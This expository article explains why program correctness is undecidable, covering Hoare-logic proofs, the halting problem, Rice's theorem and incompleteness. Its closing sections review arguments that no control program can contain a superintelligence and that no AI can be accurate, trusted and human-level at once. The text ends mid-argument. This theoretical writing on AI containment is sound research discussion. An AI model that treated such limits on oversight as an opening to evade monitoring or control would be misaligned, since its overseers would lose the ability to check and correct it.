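# Undecidability of program correctness and whether AI can verify or write provably correct software

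## What it means to prove a program correct

Program verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving mathematically that a program does what it should. A well-known theorem shows that program correctness is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and every precise statement of what it must do, whether the program complies. Engineers have still proved many particular programs correct, and AI systems have begun to write programs along with their proofs. How far the theorem limits those systems is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing what such a proof contains.

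### Programs and specifications

What a program does depends on the rules of the language it is written in. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the factorial, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n, written almost identically in Haskell and OCaml. For n = 30, the Haskell version returns the right answer, which has 33 digits. The OCaml version returns 458,793,068,007,522,304, which is far too small. OCaml's ordinary integers have a fixed size and wrap round when a result is too large.

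Whether the OCaml program is wrong depends on what it was meant to do. It gives the right answer as long as n doesn't exceed 20. A specification settles such questions in advance by stating precisely and formally what a program must do, usually as conditions on its inputs and outputs. The condition on the inputs is the precondition (here, "n is a whole number from 0 to 20"), and the condition on the outputs is the postcondition ("the result is the factorial of n"). Whoever runs the program has to make sure that the precondition holds, and the specification requires nothing of the program when it doesn't.

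A specification can also require less than its author intended. The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses the absolute value of a number x as its example. A natural first postcondition is that the result y must be at least 0, but a program that returns 0 for every input meets that condition. The specification defines the absolute value only once the author adds that y must equal either x or −x.

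A program is correct only with respect to a specification, and its correctness can be partial or total. A program is partially correct if, whenever it stops on a permitted input, its output meets the specification. It is totally correct if it also stops on every permitted input.

### Division by repeated subtraction

The classic example comes from the computer scientist Tony Hoare. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, took a program that divides x by y using nothing but subtraction and counting:

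```
r := x
q := 0
while r ≥ y do
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

The sign := means "set to". The variable r starts as the whole of x, and the loop keeps taking y away from it while q counts how often. Let the precondition be that x and y are whole numbers with x ≥ 0 and y > 0. The postcondition is the schoolbook definition of a quotient and a remainder: x = q·y + r, with 0 ≤ r < y. For x = 17 and y = 5 the run goes like this:

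| Moment | r | q | q·y + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the loop | 17 | 0 | 0 + 17 = 17 |
| after pass 1 | 12 | 1 | 5 + 12 = 17 |
| after pass 2 | 7 | 2 | 10 + 7 = 17 |
| after pass 3 | 2 | 3 | 15 + 2 = 17 |

Now r is 2, which is less than 5, so the loop ends with quotient 3 and remainder 2.

That is one run, and the program has infinitely many. They differ in length too, since the number of passes depends on the input, so nobody can prove the program correct by following its runs one after another. The last column of the table shows the way out. Both r and q change at every pass, but q·y + r stays at 17. A statement that is true before a loop starts and stays true after each pass is a loop invariant, and here the useful one is

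x = q·y + r, and r ≥ 0.

It holds at the start, because r is then x and q is 0, so the equation reads x = 0·y + x, and the precondition guarantees x ≥ 0. Suppose it holds before some pass. The pass replaces r by r − y and q by q + 1, and

(q + 1)·y + (r − y) = q·y + y + r − y = q·y + r = x,

so the equation survives. The new r is still at least 0, because the loop body runs only when r ≥ y. By induction the invariant holds after every pass, however many there are. When the loop ends, its condition has become false, which means r < y. Put that next to the invariant and the result is x = q·y + r with 0 ≤ r < y, which is the postcondition. This argument establishes partial correctness.

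Total correctness also requires that the loop terminates. Every pass lowers r by at least 1, because y is a whole number greater than 0. Since r never drops below 0, the loop stops after at most x passes, so the program is totally correct.

The ideas behind this argument predate Hoare's paper. *Fifty years of Hoare's logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces them to a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing proposed that programmers supply assertions for a checker to confirm one by one, along with a quantity that keeps decreasing until the machine stops. *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) turned this into a formal method for flowcharts, with an assertion attached to each connection between steps. To prove termination, Floyd allowed any measure whose values cannot decrease forever, such as pairs of whole numbers in dictionary order, which suit nested loops. Hoare adapted the method to ordinary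 program text, with a rule of inference for each construct of the language. In modern notation, {P} S {Q} means that if P holds before S runs, and S stops, then Q holds afterwards.

The words "and S stops" matter. Hoare proved the division program in twelve numbered lines, but conceded that the rules gave "no basis for a proof that a program successfully terminates". His theorem allows y to be any non-negative integer, including 0, for which the program never stops.

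When x = 17 and y = 0, the program never stops. Each pass subtracts 0 from r and adds 1 to q, so r stays at 17, the test r ≥ y always succeeds, and q keeps growing. The invariant remains true, since 17 = q·0 + 17 for any q, but termination depended on r decreasing. Hoare's theorem still holds because partial correctness concerns only runs that stop, but the program is not totally correct. It could not have stopped with an acceptable answer for this input, because the postcondition would require a remainder that is at least 0 and also less than 0.

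Partial correctness alone can be very easy to achieve, since a program that loops forever on every input is partially correct with respect to every specification. Apt and Olderog repair the division example by adding y > 0 to the precondition and the invariant, and using r as the decreasing quantity. Filliâtre's *Euclidean division* gives the repaired version in a form that the verification tool Why3 can check. It has one line each for the precondition, the postcondition, the invariant and the decreasing quantity, and the code is hardly longer than these annotations.

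### Testing and proof

Most programmers instead gain confidence in a program by running it on a selection of inputs and checking the results. The table for 17 and 5 is one such test. The program passes it, and would pass thousands more with y greater than 0.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long it would take to test a circuit exhaustively. The circuit, in a computer at his university, multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, would have taken more than 10,000 years. At a billion multiplications a second, it would now take about seven months, but doing the same for the 64-bit numbers that are usual today would take around 10^22 years. Yet users want every product to be right, because nobody can predict which few multiplications the circuit will perform. Dijkstra's much-quoted conclusion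 was that testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. Non-termination is especially hard to test for. If the division program is still running after an hour, it may be looping forever because y is 0, or it may just need more time because x is enormous and y is small.

Dijkstra's conclusion has exceptions. Hillel Wayne's *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with few enough inputs can be tested on all of them, and that a proof can sometimes reduce infinitely many cases to a handful that can then be tested. Wayne's larger point is that tests can miss real bugs, while provers can report bugs that don't exist. One example is a function that finds an item in a list and returns the element before it. It fails when the item comes first, because nothing precedes it. A test catches this only if someone thinks of that case, whereas the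 prover Dafny flagged it immediately. After Wayne fixed the function, Dafny reported that a certain list might be empty. The list could not be empty, because the function had just found an item in it, but Dafny had failed to derive that.

A sound verifier never accepts an incorrect program, though it may fail to answer. A complete verifier accepts every correct program. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a tool that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Practical verifiers are designed to be sound but raise some false alarms, so the user has to work out what a rejection means. The guide to Dafny gives two main causes, either that the code doesn't match the specification or that the prover isn't capable enough, and says that telling them apart can be difficult. Wayne had this difficulty. Besides the false alarm, the repaired example had a real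 mistake in its specification, which Wayne noticed only while checking the article for errors.

Wayne also argues that a little testing may well find a real bug, while a little verification is almost useless. That seems right for a small team with a deadline. The argument is weaker where one failure in a billion runs would be a disaster, and it depends on proofs taking a lot of human labor, which AI might change.

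### Automated verifiers and proof assistants

Two families of tools make such proofs practical. With an automated verifier, such as Dafny, Verus (for the language Rust) or GNATprove (for a subset of Ada), the programmer writes the code together with its specification and loop invariants. The tool turns these into logical conditions without loops. For the division program, the conditions are that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass through the loop preserves it, that it yields the postcondition on exit, and that r decreases without going below 0. The tool sends the conditions to an SMT solver, a program that decides or tries to decide whether formulas about numbers, arrays and the like can be true. Floyd sketched this arrangement in 1967. The programmer would attach assertions to the entrances of the program and to one connection in each innermost loop, and a verifying program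 would fill in the remaining assertions and attempt the proof.

In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, the author states the program's correctness as a theorem and builds the proof step by step, usually with tactics, which are commands such as "argue by induction on n" or "rewrite with this equation". *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI systems that write programs along with machine-checked proofs, notes that in Dafny and Verus the proof is interleaved with the code, while in Lean the program is a definition and its correctness is a separate theorem with its own proof.

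The two designs reflect a trade-off that Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes: restricting the underlying mathematics tends to make reasoning easier to automate, but makes the logic less powerful and general. Dafny's solver may settle a condition in a second with no help, or it may fail with little indication why. A Lean user can state and prove nearly anything in mathematics, but has to supply much more of the argument.

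Either way, someone or something has to find the proof, and for programs with loops this largely means finding invariants. The statement r ≥ 0 is an invariant of the division loop, but it is too weak because it doesn't constrain x or q. The statement q = 3 is true at the end of the run on 17 and 5, but it is false at the start. A useful invariant must be true at every pass and strong enough to imply the postcondition when the loop ends. For this loop, we can find one by dropping r < y from the postcondition, since that part is true anyway when the loop ends. No method works for every loop, and in a large program one invariant may depend on dozens of others. Hoare expected proofs of nontrivial programs to stay rare until much more powerful techniques arrived. In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues still called formal verification a niche practice, because it takes much more human labor than programming.

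Checking a finished proof takes no ingenuity. Each of Hoare's twelve lines follows from earlier lines by a named rule, is an instance of the assignment axiom, or states a fact of arithmetic that has its own short proof from axioms. A checker confirms a use of the assignment axiom by testing whether one piece of text results from another by substitution. A program that tests each step of a formal proof in this way is called a proof checker, and it can be small. The online guide *What is the kernel?* explains that to trust a Lean proof, one needs to rely only on the kernel, the small program that checks the finished proof, and can ignore any bugs in the search that produced it.

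Other people can also write their own checkers. Lean (2026) lists kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, on the reasoning that a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug that neither would catch alone. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) describes one that runs 20% to 50% slower than the original and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics. Users must still trust a few things besides the checker, including the compiler, the hardware and the specification, but they don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, whether a careful mathematician or an AI system that succeeded after many wrong guesses.

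When a search for a proof fails because the solver times out or the person writing the proof runs out of ideas, the program may be wrong, or it may be correct and nobody has found the proof yet. No algorithm can always determine which, because no algorithm can solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops.

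## Why no algorithm can decide whether every program is correct

The division program never stops on 17 and 0 because r stays at 17 forever. Other programs run forever without repeating anything. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, describe one that searches ever larger numbers for twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose we change it to take a number n and stop at the first pair above n. The new program stops on every input only if there are infinitely many twin primes, and mathematicians didn't know whether there are when Hamkins and Nenu wrote.

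The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Running the program gives the answer if it stops, but a program that has been running for a year might still stop later. The problem is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that some algorithm outputs yes whenever the answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no. It is not decidable, because no algorithm always stops and gives the correct answer for every program and input.

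### The halting problem

Suppose that someone has written a function `halts(p, x)` that always stops, returning true if program p stops on input x and false if it doesn't. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as input to another program or even to itself. That makes it possible to write this:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

Suppose we run `contrary` on its own text. If `halts(contrary, contrary)` returns true, `contrary` loops forever, so the answer was wrong. If it returns false, `contrary` stops, so the answer was wrong again. Since `halts` always returns true or false, it cannot be correct on every instance, so the `halts` we assumed cannot exist.

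This is a diagonal argument. It uses an infinite table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text, where each entry records whether the row's program stops on the column's text. On the text of any program p, `contrary` stops if and only if p does not stop on that text. Its row would therefore have to differ from every row in the table, including its own, which is impossible.

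The argument doesn't depend on how `halts` works, which is why some writers apply it to AI systems too. If any real termination checker replaces `halts`, the argument produces a specific program for which the checker gives either a wrong answer or no answer. A checker that is never wrong must therefore fail to answer for some programs.

Hamkins and Nenu show that Alan Turing deserves only qualified credit for this proof, which textbooks usually attribute to him. Turing's paper doesn't contain the word "halt", and he designed the machines in it to run forever, printing the binary digits of a number. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Christopher Strachey restated the proof for ordinary computer programs in a 1965 letter, and according to a blog post by egdaylight, several people wrote to *The Computer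 Journal* to disagree.

Turing (1936) proved a very similar result in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. He called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many digits, and showed that no machine can test every other machine for this. If such a tester existed, it could be used to build a machine H that goes through all machine descriptions in order, tests each, and prints the nth digit of the nth circle-free machine. Every stage of H's work would end, so H would be circle-free. But H would eventually reach its own description. To find the digit it needs there, it would have to simulate itself up to that same point, which would require another simulation, without end. H would therefore print no more digits, which contradicts its being circle-free. Turing knew a more direct proof but worried that it might leave readers feeling that "there must be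 something wrong".

Turing then showed that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol, such as 0. This is essentially the halting problem, because a program that stops can be changed to print a 0 instead of stopping.

These proofs concern Turing's machines, so they apply to all algorithms only if every algorithm can run on such a machine. Turing argued that a person calculating on paper can distinguish only finitely many symbols at a glance and has only finitely many relevant states of mind, so a machine can imitate every step. He conceded that such arguments are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". The claim that every algorithm can run on a Turing machine, now known as the Church–Turing thesis, has held up well. Alonzo Church arrived at an equivalent definition of computability by a very different route, and *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*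 stresses that nobody has found a counterexample. Turing's machines do, however, have unlimited tape, which no physical computer has.

### From halting to correctness

We can prove that correctness is also undecidable by showing that a method for deciding it would also decide halting. Sorting is a good example because its specification is simple. The precondition is that the input is a finite list of whole numbers. The postcondition is that the output contains the same numbers, each as often as before, in ascending order. Let `sort` be a program already proved totally correct for this specification.

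Take any program M and any input w, and write them into the text of a new program:

```
slow_start(list):
    run M on w
    return sort(list)
```

If M halts on w, the first line of `slow_start` finishes and the second returns the sorted list, so the program is totally correct. If M doesn't halt on w, `slow_start` never returns, so it isn't totally correct. The text of `slow_start` can be generated mechanically from M and w without running the program. An algorithm that decided total correctness for every program could therefore be used to decide whether any M halts on any w, which no algorithm can do.

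The argument uses a single specification and varies only the program. The impossibility therefore doesn't depend on exotic specifications, and it would apply even to a verifier that only checks whether programs sort correctly.

One might object that all the trouble came from termination. `slow_start` is partially correct whatever M does, because a program that never stops never returns a wrong answer. Perhaps programmers could agree to write only programs that are certain to stop, and a verifier would then merely have to check their answers. A second program shows that this does not help:

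```
late_error(list):
    n := length of list
    run M on w for at most n steps
    if M has halted:
        return sort(list) with an extra 0 at the end
    else:
        return sort(list)
```

This program always stops, since it simulates at most n steps and then sorts. It is also fast, because the simulation adds little to the sorting time. Suppose M halts on w after exactly one million steps. Then `late_error` sorts every list of up to 999,999 numbers correctly, but adds an extra 0 to every longer list. If M never halts on w, `late_error` sorts every list correctly. So `late_error` is correct exactly when M does *not* halt on w. An algorithm that could decide partial correctness would again solve the halting problem, even if it worked only for programs that always stop.

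Testing is a poor way to find the fault in `late_error`, because every test passes until the list is long enough, and nothing indicates how long that is. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* considers the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states can take before halting (a machine's states are roughly the lines of its program). For six states, the number exceeds 7.4 × 10^36,534. With the right six-state machine inside it, `late_error` would correctly sort every list shorter than that number and then fail. No computer could hold a list long enough to expose the fault, so the fault would be harmless in practice, but the program would still violate its specification. No algorithm can compute an upper limit on the number of steps for every n. If one could, running M up to that limit would settle whether it ever halts.

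Correctness becomes decidable again if the program always stops and the precondition also allows only finitely many inputs, such as lists of at most twenty 64-bit numbers. An algorithm can then, in principle, try them all. A finite set of inputs isn't enough by itself, because `slow_start` is undecidable even when the precondition permits only one list.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends this result beyond sorting. It states that no nontrivial semantic property of programs is decidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on the function a program computes, including which inputs the program never stops on, and not on how its text is written. It is nontrivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

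For the proof, let `good` be a program that has the property and `bad` one that lacks it. Given M and w, build two programs:

```
then_good(x):
    run M on w
    return good(x)

then_bad(x):
    run M on w
    return bad(x)
```

If M halts on w, `then_good` computes the same function as `good` and so has the property, while `then_bad` computes the same function as `bad` and lacks it. A decider for the property would give different answers for the two programs. If M doesn't halt on w, neither program halts on any input. Both then compute the same function, which is undefined everywhere, so a semantic property must hold for both or neither, and the decider would give the same answer for both. Comparing the two answers would show whether M halts on w.

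The usual proof uses one program instead of two, and needs separate cases depending on whether a program that never stops has the property. The two-program approach comes from *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026), where the programs search for whole-number solutions to a polynomial equation instead of running M. Mathematicians finished proving in 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. Brossard uses this result to prove Rice's theorem without a program that refers to itself, then derives the undecidability of halting from Rice's theorem. Brossard also formalized the proof in Rocq, a proof assistant, which checked it.

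The word "nontrivial" excludes properties that all programs have and properties that none have. Both are easy to decide, since an algorithm can return the same answer every time. For partial correctness, the trivial specifications are those that accept any output. For total correctness, a specification that accepts any output still requires the program to stop on every permitted input, which some programs do and others don't. The trivial specifications for total correctness are those that no program can meet, such as one that calls for division by 0, and those that permit no inputs. For every other specification, correctness is a nontrivial semantic property and Rice's theorem applies.

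Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties that aren't semantic. "Halts within 1,000 steps on this input" isn't semantic, because two programs can compute the same function at different speeds. It is also decidable, by running the program for 1,000 steps. "Contains no loops" and "is under 100 lines long" aren't semantic either, and an algorithm can check them by reading the text. But such a property may be undecidable for another reason. The web page *The Halting Problem* gives the example of whether a program will ever execute line 26. This isn't semantic, because it depends on how the text is laid out. But anyone who could always answer it could put M on the lines before 26 and learn whether M halts.

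The theorem was originally about sets of numbers. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no algorithm can decide from a program any nontrivial property of the set of values the program outputs. Rice added that the result still holds if one considers only programs that stop on every input, or even only those that compute primitive recursive functions. Primitive recursive functions are those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of passes is fixed before the loop begins.

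*Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) says that Rice's theorem is false for the primitive recursive functions. The apparent contradiction arises because Matos considers properties of the function, not just of its set of values. One such property is "returns 7 on input 0", which we can decide for a program that always stops by running it once on 0. Guaranteed termination therefore makes some semantic properties decidable, but `late_error` shows that correctness on infinitely many inputs isn't one of them.

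### Comparing two programs

Two programs are equivalent if they stop on the same inputs and give the same outputs there. Equivalence is undecidable because `slow_start` is equivalent to `sort` exactly when M halts on w. It remains undecidable for programs that always stop, because `late_error` is equivalent to `sort` exactly when M doesn't halt on w. Matos uses a similar bounded simulation to prove that equivalence is undecidable even for primitive recursive functions.

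Writing the specification as a program does not make correctness decidable. A team could keep a slow, simple version of the software as a reference and require the fast version to agree with it on every input. Such a specification may be easier to write and to test against, but checking the fast version against it is a case of program equivalence, which is undecidable in general.

When a specification permits exactly one output for each input, as the sorting specification does, a program is totally correct exactly when it is equivalent to a program known to be correct. Many specifications permit several outputs for the same input. If the task is to return the position of a given number in a list and the number occurs twice, two correct programs may return different positions, and so not be equivalent. Calling a program "equivalent to the specification" can then only mean that it always returns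 a permitted output, which is the definition of total correctness.

### Degrees of undecidability

Some undecidable questions are harder than others, and they differ in what a search can achieve. If a program isn't partially correct, it stops with a wrong output on some input, and a systematic search will find that input. The search runs the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on, checking every output that appears. A run that never stops can't block the search, because each round is finite, and every input eventually gets as many steps as it needs. If the program is partially correct, though, the search goes on forever, and its failure to find an error never proves that there is none.

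For total correctness, even this half of the answer is unavailable, because the program may fail by running forever on some permitted input. Running it for any finite time cannot show that it will never halt.

The arithmetical hierarchy classifies such questions by the pattern of "for every" and "there is" needed to state them. Σ means that the statement begins with "there is", Π means that it begins with "for every", and the number counts the alternating blocks of these phrases. The table assumes that an algorithm can check whether a given output meets the specification for a given input. *Program Synthesis is Σ₃⁰-Complete* (Kim, 2024) notes that most specifications used in verification are of this kind.

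| Question | Form | Can a search confirm yes? | Can a search confirm no? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the program stop on this input? | there is a time at which it has stopped | yes | no | Σ1 |
| Is it partially correct? | for every input and every time, if it has stopped by then, the output is right | no | yes | Π1 |
| Is it totally correct? | for every input there is a time by which it has stopped with a right output | no | no | Π2 |
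| Are two programs equivalent? | for every input, either neither ever stops or there is a time by which both have stopped with the same output | no | no | Π2 |
| Does any program meet this specification? | there is a program such that for every input there is a time by which it has stopped with a right output | no | no | Σ3 |

Each of these questions is among the hardest in its class, in the sense that an algorithm for it would yield an algorithm for every other question in the class. If two programs are both certain to stop, any difference between them shows up after finitely many steps, so the question of whether they are equivalent drops to Π1. Matos proves this for primitive recursive functions.

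An oracle that answered every halting question correctly would make partial correctness decidable but not total correctness, which shows that Π2 is harder than Π1. To decide partial correctness, one could write a program that searches for a wrong output and ask the oracle whether the search ever stops. For total correctness, one could ask the oracle whether the program stops on each input in turn, and check the output if it does. This would uncover any failure, including a failure to stop, but if the program were correct, the checking would never end.

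The last row of the table concerns writing programs instead of checking them. Kim proves that deciding whether any program can meet a specification is even harder than deciding whether a given program meets it. With an oracle for total correctness, one could try all possible programs in order of length and stop at the first correct one, but the search would never end if no correct program existed. This result is about a method that works for every specification, so it doesn't imply that programs are hard to write for the specifications people care about. Kim presents the classification partly as a guide to which restrictions make the task easier.

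The Π1 row implies that a sound verifier must miss some correct programs, however long it runs. Suppose a verifier were both sound and complete, though it might run forever on some incorrect programs. We could run it on `late_error` while running M on w alongside. If M halts, the run of M ends. If M doesn't halt, `late_error` is correct and the verifier accepts it. One of these must happen, so the two runs together would decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

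### Correct programs without proofs

That result also applies to formal proof. It covers any proof system in which an algorithm can check proofs, such as the logic of a proof assistant, provided the system is sound, meaning that it proves a program correct only if it is. A verifier could generate every possible text, shortest first, run the proof checker on each one, and accept the program when it finds a proof of correctness. This verifier would be hopelessly slow, but it would be sound, and it would find a proof whenever one existed. By the earlier result it must still miss some correct programs, so those programs have no proof in the system. Some of them are versions of `late_error`, so they are short, fast and certain to stop, and they sort every list correctly.

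This is a form of the incompleteness theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved by other means in 1931, before anyone had defined a computing machine. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) derives it the same way, by running a program in parallel with a search for a proof that the program never halts. *Turing Machines and Understanding Computational Complexity* (2012) states the result for every sound theory that includes Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) and whose axioms a program can list. For each such theory, there is a computation that never halts, but the theory contains no proof that it never halts.

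The argument so far shows only that unprovable cases exist. Oberhoff (2019), in *Incompleteness Ex Machina*, constructs one. Let S be the proof system, and consider this program:

```
seek(p):
    for every text t, shortest first:
        if t is a proof in S that p never stops on input p:
            stop
```

When `seek` runs on its own text, it searches for a proof in S that this very run never stops. If S contained such a proof, `seek` would find it and stop, and S would have proved something false. Since S is sound, it contains no such proof, so `seek` runs forever. It is therefore true that the run never stops, but S cannot prove it.

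With `seek` as the program M and the text of `seek` as the input w, `late_error` sorts every list correctly. If S could prove this, a few routine steps would extend the proof to show that `seek` runs forever, but S has no proof of that. So S cannot prove this sorting program correct, although the argument above shows that it is correct if S is sound. A stronger system that has the soundness of S as an extra axiom can prove it correct too. But the stronger system has its own correct program that it cannot prove correct. That program is built from a version of `seek` that searches through the stronger system's proofs.

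Programs like this can be small. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* describes one that derives theorems one after another from ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics, and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the program never stops, but ZFC cannot prove this because, by another theorem of Gödel's, it cannot prove its own consistency. Stefan O'Rear built a 1,919-state Turing machine that ZFC cannot prove runs forever, and the essay compares its size to 100 to 200 lines of Python. Later machines are smaller. bbchallenge's wiki page *Logical independence* includes a 493-state machine that Matthew House published in February 2026. Even ZFC strengthened with an additional axiom cannot prove that this machine runs forever.

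People designed all these programs to be unprovable, and each has a proof search or something equivalent at its core. They show that the gap exists and that a program doesn't have to be huge to fall into it, but they aren't evidence of how often ordinary programs do so by accident.

The gap comes from the assumptions about data that proofs need, not from the rules for reasoning about programs. Stephen Cook proved that Hoare's rules are enough to derive every true statement of partial correctness about programs with while-loops, on two conditions that *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* sets out. The language of assertions must be able to express the intermediate assertions that the proof needs, and every true statement about the data must be available as an assumption. No proof system can satisfy the second condition in general, because no mechanical procedure can list all the truths of arithmetic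 and no falsehoods. For `late_error`, the missing assumption is that for every n, M has not halted on w after n steps, which can be encoded as a statement about whole numbers.

### One method for all programs

The theorem is that for every algorithm there is a program and a specification on which it fails to give the right answer. But no program makes every algorithm fail. Any particular program either meets its specification or doesn't, so either the algorithm that always answers yes or the one that always answers no is right about it. Neither gives people a reason to believe its answer, as a proof would. Incompleteness is similar in that for every sound proof system there is a correct program that it cannot prove correct, but each correct program can be proved correct in some sound system, if only in one that takes its correctness as an axiom. Such an axiom would not convince anyone who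 doubted the program, so it still matters which axioms people have good reason to accept.

The theorem still allows success in individual cases, as Rice noted in the 1953 paper: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Hoare's proof of the division program is an example, and even `late_error` can be easy to verify. If M is the division program and w is the inputs 17 and 0, the loop invariant "r = 17 and y = 0" proves that M never halts on w, so this version of `late_error` sorts every list correctly.

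## The view that the limit binds every AI

An AI system that runs on a computer is a program, so the halting theorem applies to it. No AI, however capable, can be a sound and complete verifier for all programs, and neither side of the dispute about AI denies this.

Some researchers draw much stronger conclusions. They argue that people can never fully verify an advanced AI, that nobody can contain a superintelligence, or that no AI can be accurate, trusted and as good at reasoning as a person all at once.

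### A regress of verifiers

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy named the first of these conclusions "unverifiability". In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016; published in a journal in 2017), he observes that a proof is only as trustworthy as its checker. The checker may contain a mistake, so it needs a checker of its own, and so on without end. Having a checker verify itself doesn't help, because a mistake in it may cause it to report that it is correct. In practice, the last checker is usually a human, whose reasoning nobody knows how to verify. More checking therefore raises the probability that a proof is right but never brings it to 100%. Yampolskiy treats software verification as a special case of proof checking, and AI as a special case of software.

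This regress has little to do with undecidability. It would arise even if the halting problem were decidable, since people would still have to trust the program that decided it. It also affects every piece of human knowledge, including Pythagoras' theorem, so it gives no special reason to doubt proofs about AI. Yampolskiy accepts this and says the paper's own argument is "certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is".

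The practical question is how much doubt remains. Checking a proof with several independent kernels, such as those that exist for Lean, can make that doubt very small, and Yampolskiy acknowledges that repeated checking can give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". He nevertheless concludes that AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe", arguing that an AI could itself serve as a verifier and no verifier is certain. By that standard, a system with a one-in-a-trillion chance of an undetected error would also be unverifiable.

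Yampolskiy lists Rice's theorem among several further obstacles. He also quotes the researcher David Jilk's claim, which does depend on undecidability, that no general automated procedure can verify that an agent always obeys a given set of rules.

### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, proved a version of it for harm. They imagine a control program that receives an AI program and its input, which may describe the state of the whole world. The control program must let the AI run if it will not harm humans and block it if it will. To show that this is impossible, they use a construction much like `slow_start`:

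```
halt_harm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm_humans()
```

Running T in isolation harms nobody, so `halt_harm` does harm exactly when T halts on I. A control program that always correctly decided whether a program does harm would therefore solve the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues connect this program to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, and that at least one of its possible actions harms humans. They also reject the idea of restricting AI to programs simple enough to verify. They argue that a machine needs a general-purpose programming language and the state of the world as its input if it is to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

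In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge objects that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can still be proved. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

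Even that restriction may be unnecessary. An interpreter that runs any program it receives, throws away the result and prints "done" can execute everything a computer can, and it is plainly harmless. Harm is undecidable for `halt_harm` because the harmful action depends on whether an arbitrary computation ends. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 paper, infers from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. This inference has the same gap, because some properties of an AI can be easy to prove even if it can compute anything a computer can. Still, the worry has some basis, since a useful AI would often act on the results of long computations.

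The definition of containment is also demanding because it requires the control program to be both sound and complete, blocking every harmful run and allowing every harmless one. A control program that blocks whatever it cannot prove harmless would be sound, and its only errors would be blocking harmless runs. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people could settle for approximate solutions with an arbitrarily small error rate. They don't mention that all of the errors could be of this kind, even though that would mean blocking some useful actions.

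Their most persuasive point doesn't depend on the theorem. People run billions of unverified programs every day, and long experience suggests they rarely do anything catastrophic, but nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence.

### An AI that is accurate and trusted

The control program in that argument has to handle every possible AI. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, instead take any single AI system and construct a problem that it cannot solve but people can. They have since revised the paper as *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, which uses three definitions:

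- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain by answering "don't know".
- A group of people trusts the system if they assume that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on a proof, on experience or on nothing much.
- A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at the same time. Let A be an AI that examines programs and answers "well-behaved" if they stop on every input, "not well-behaved" if they don't, or "don't know". Suppose for now that A always returns one of these answers and makes no random choices. The problem for A is this program:

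```
godel_program():
    if A(godel_program) = "well-behaved":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

If A answers "well-behaved", `godel_program` loops forever and the answer is false. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so the program always stops. The answer "not well-behaved" would then be false too, so A has to abstain. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program stops. They have solved a problem that A cannot, so A is not a human-level reasoner.

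The simple version fails if A might run forever, because `godel_program` would then run forever too. For the full proof, Panigrahy and Sharan replace the call to A with a finite record of one of A's runs. Their program takes another program P and a record T, and checks whether T is a correct record of A running on P and outputting "well-behaved". If it is, their program runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns something different from P's result. Otherwise it stops at once. If A is accurate, P stops whenever such a record exists, so their program always stops.

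Suppose a record existed of A calling this new program well-behaved. Given its own text and that record, the program would have to return something different from what it returns, which is impossible. The proof also covers an A that makes random choices, because any answer A could give with probability above zero would have a record.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to any nontrivial semantic property, on the condition that A always stops and that merely running A doesn't give a program the property. For the sorting specification, their construction becomes:

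```
contrary_sort(list):
    if A(contrary_sort) = "correct":
        return sort(list) with an extra 0 at the end
    else:
        return sort(list)
```

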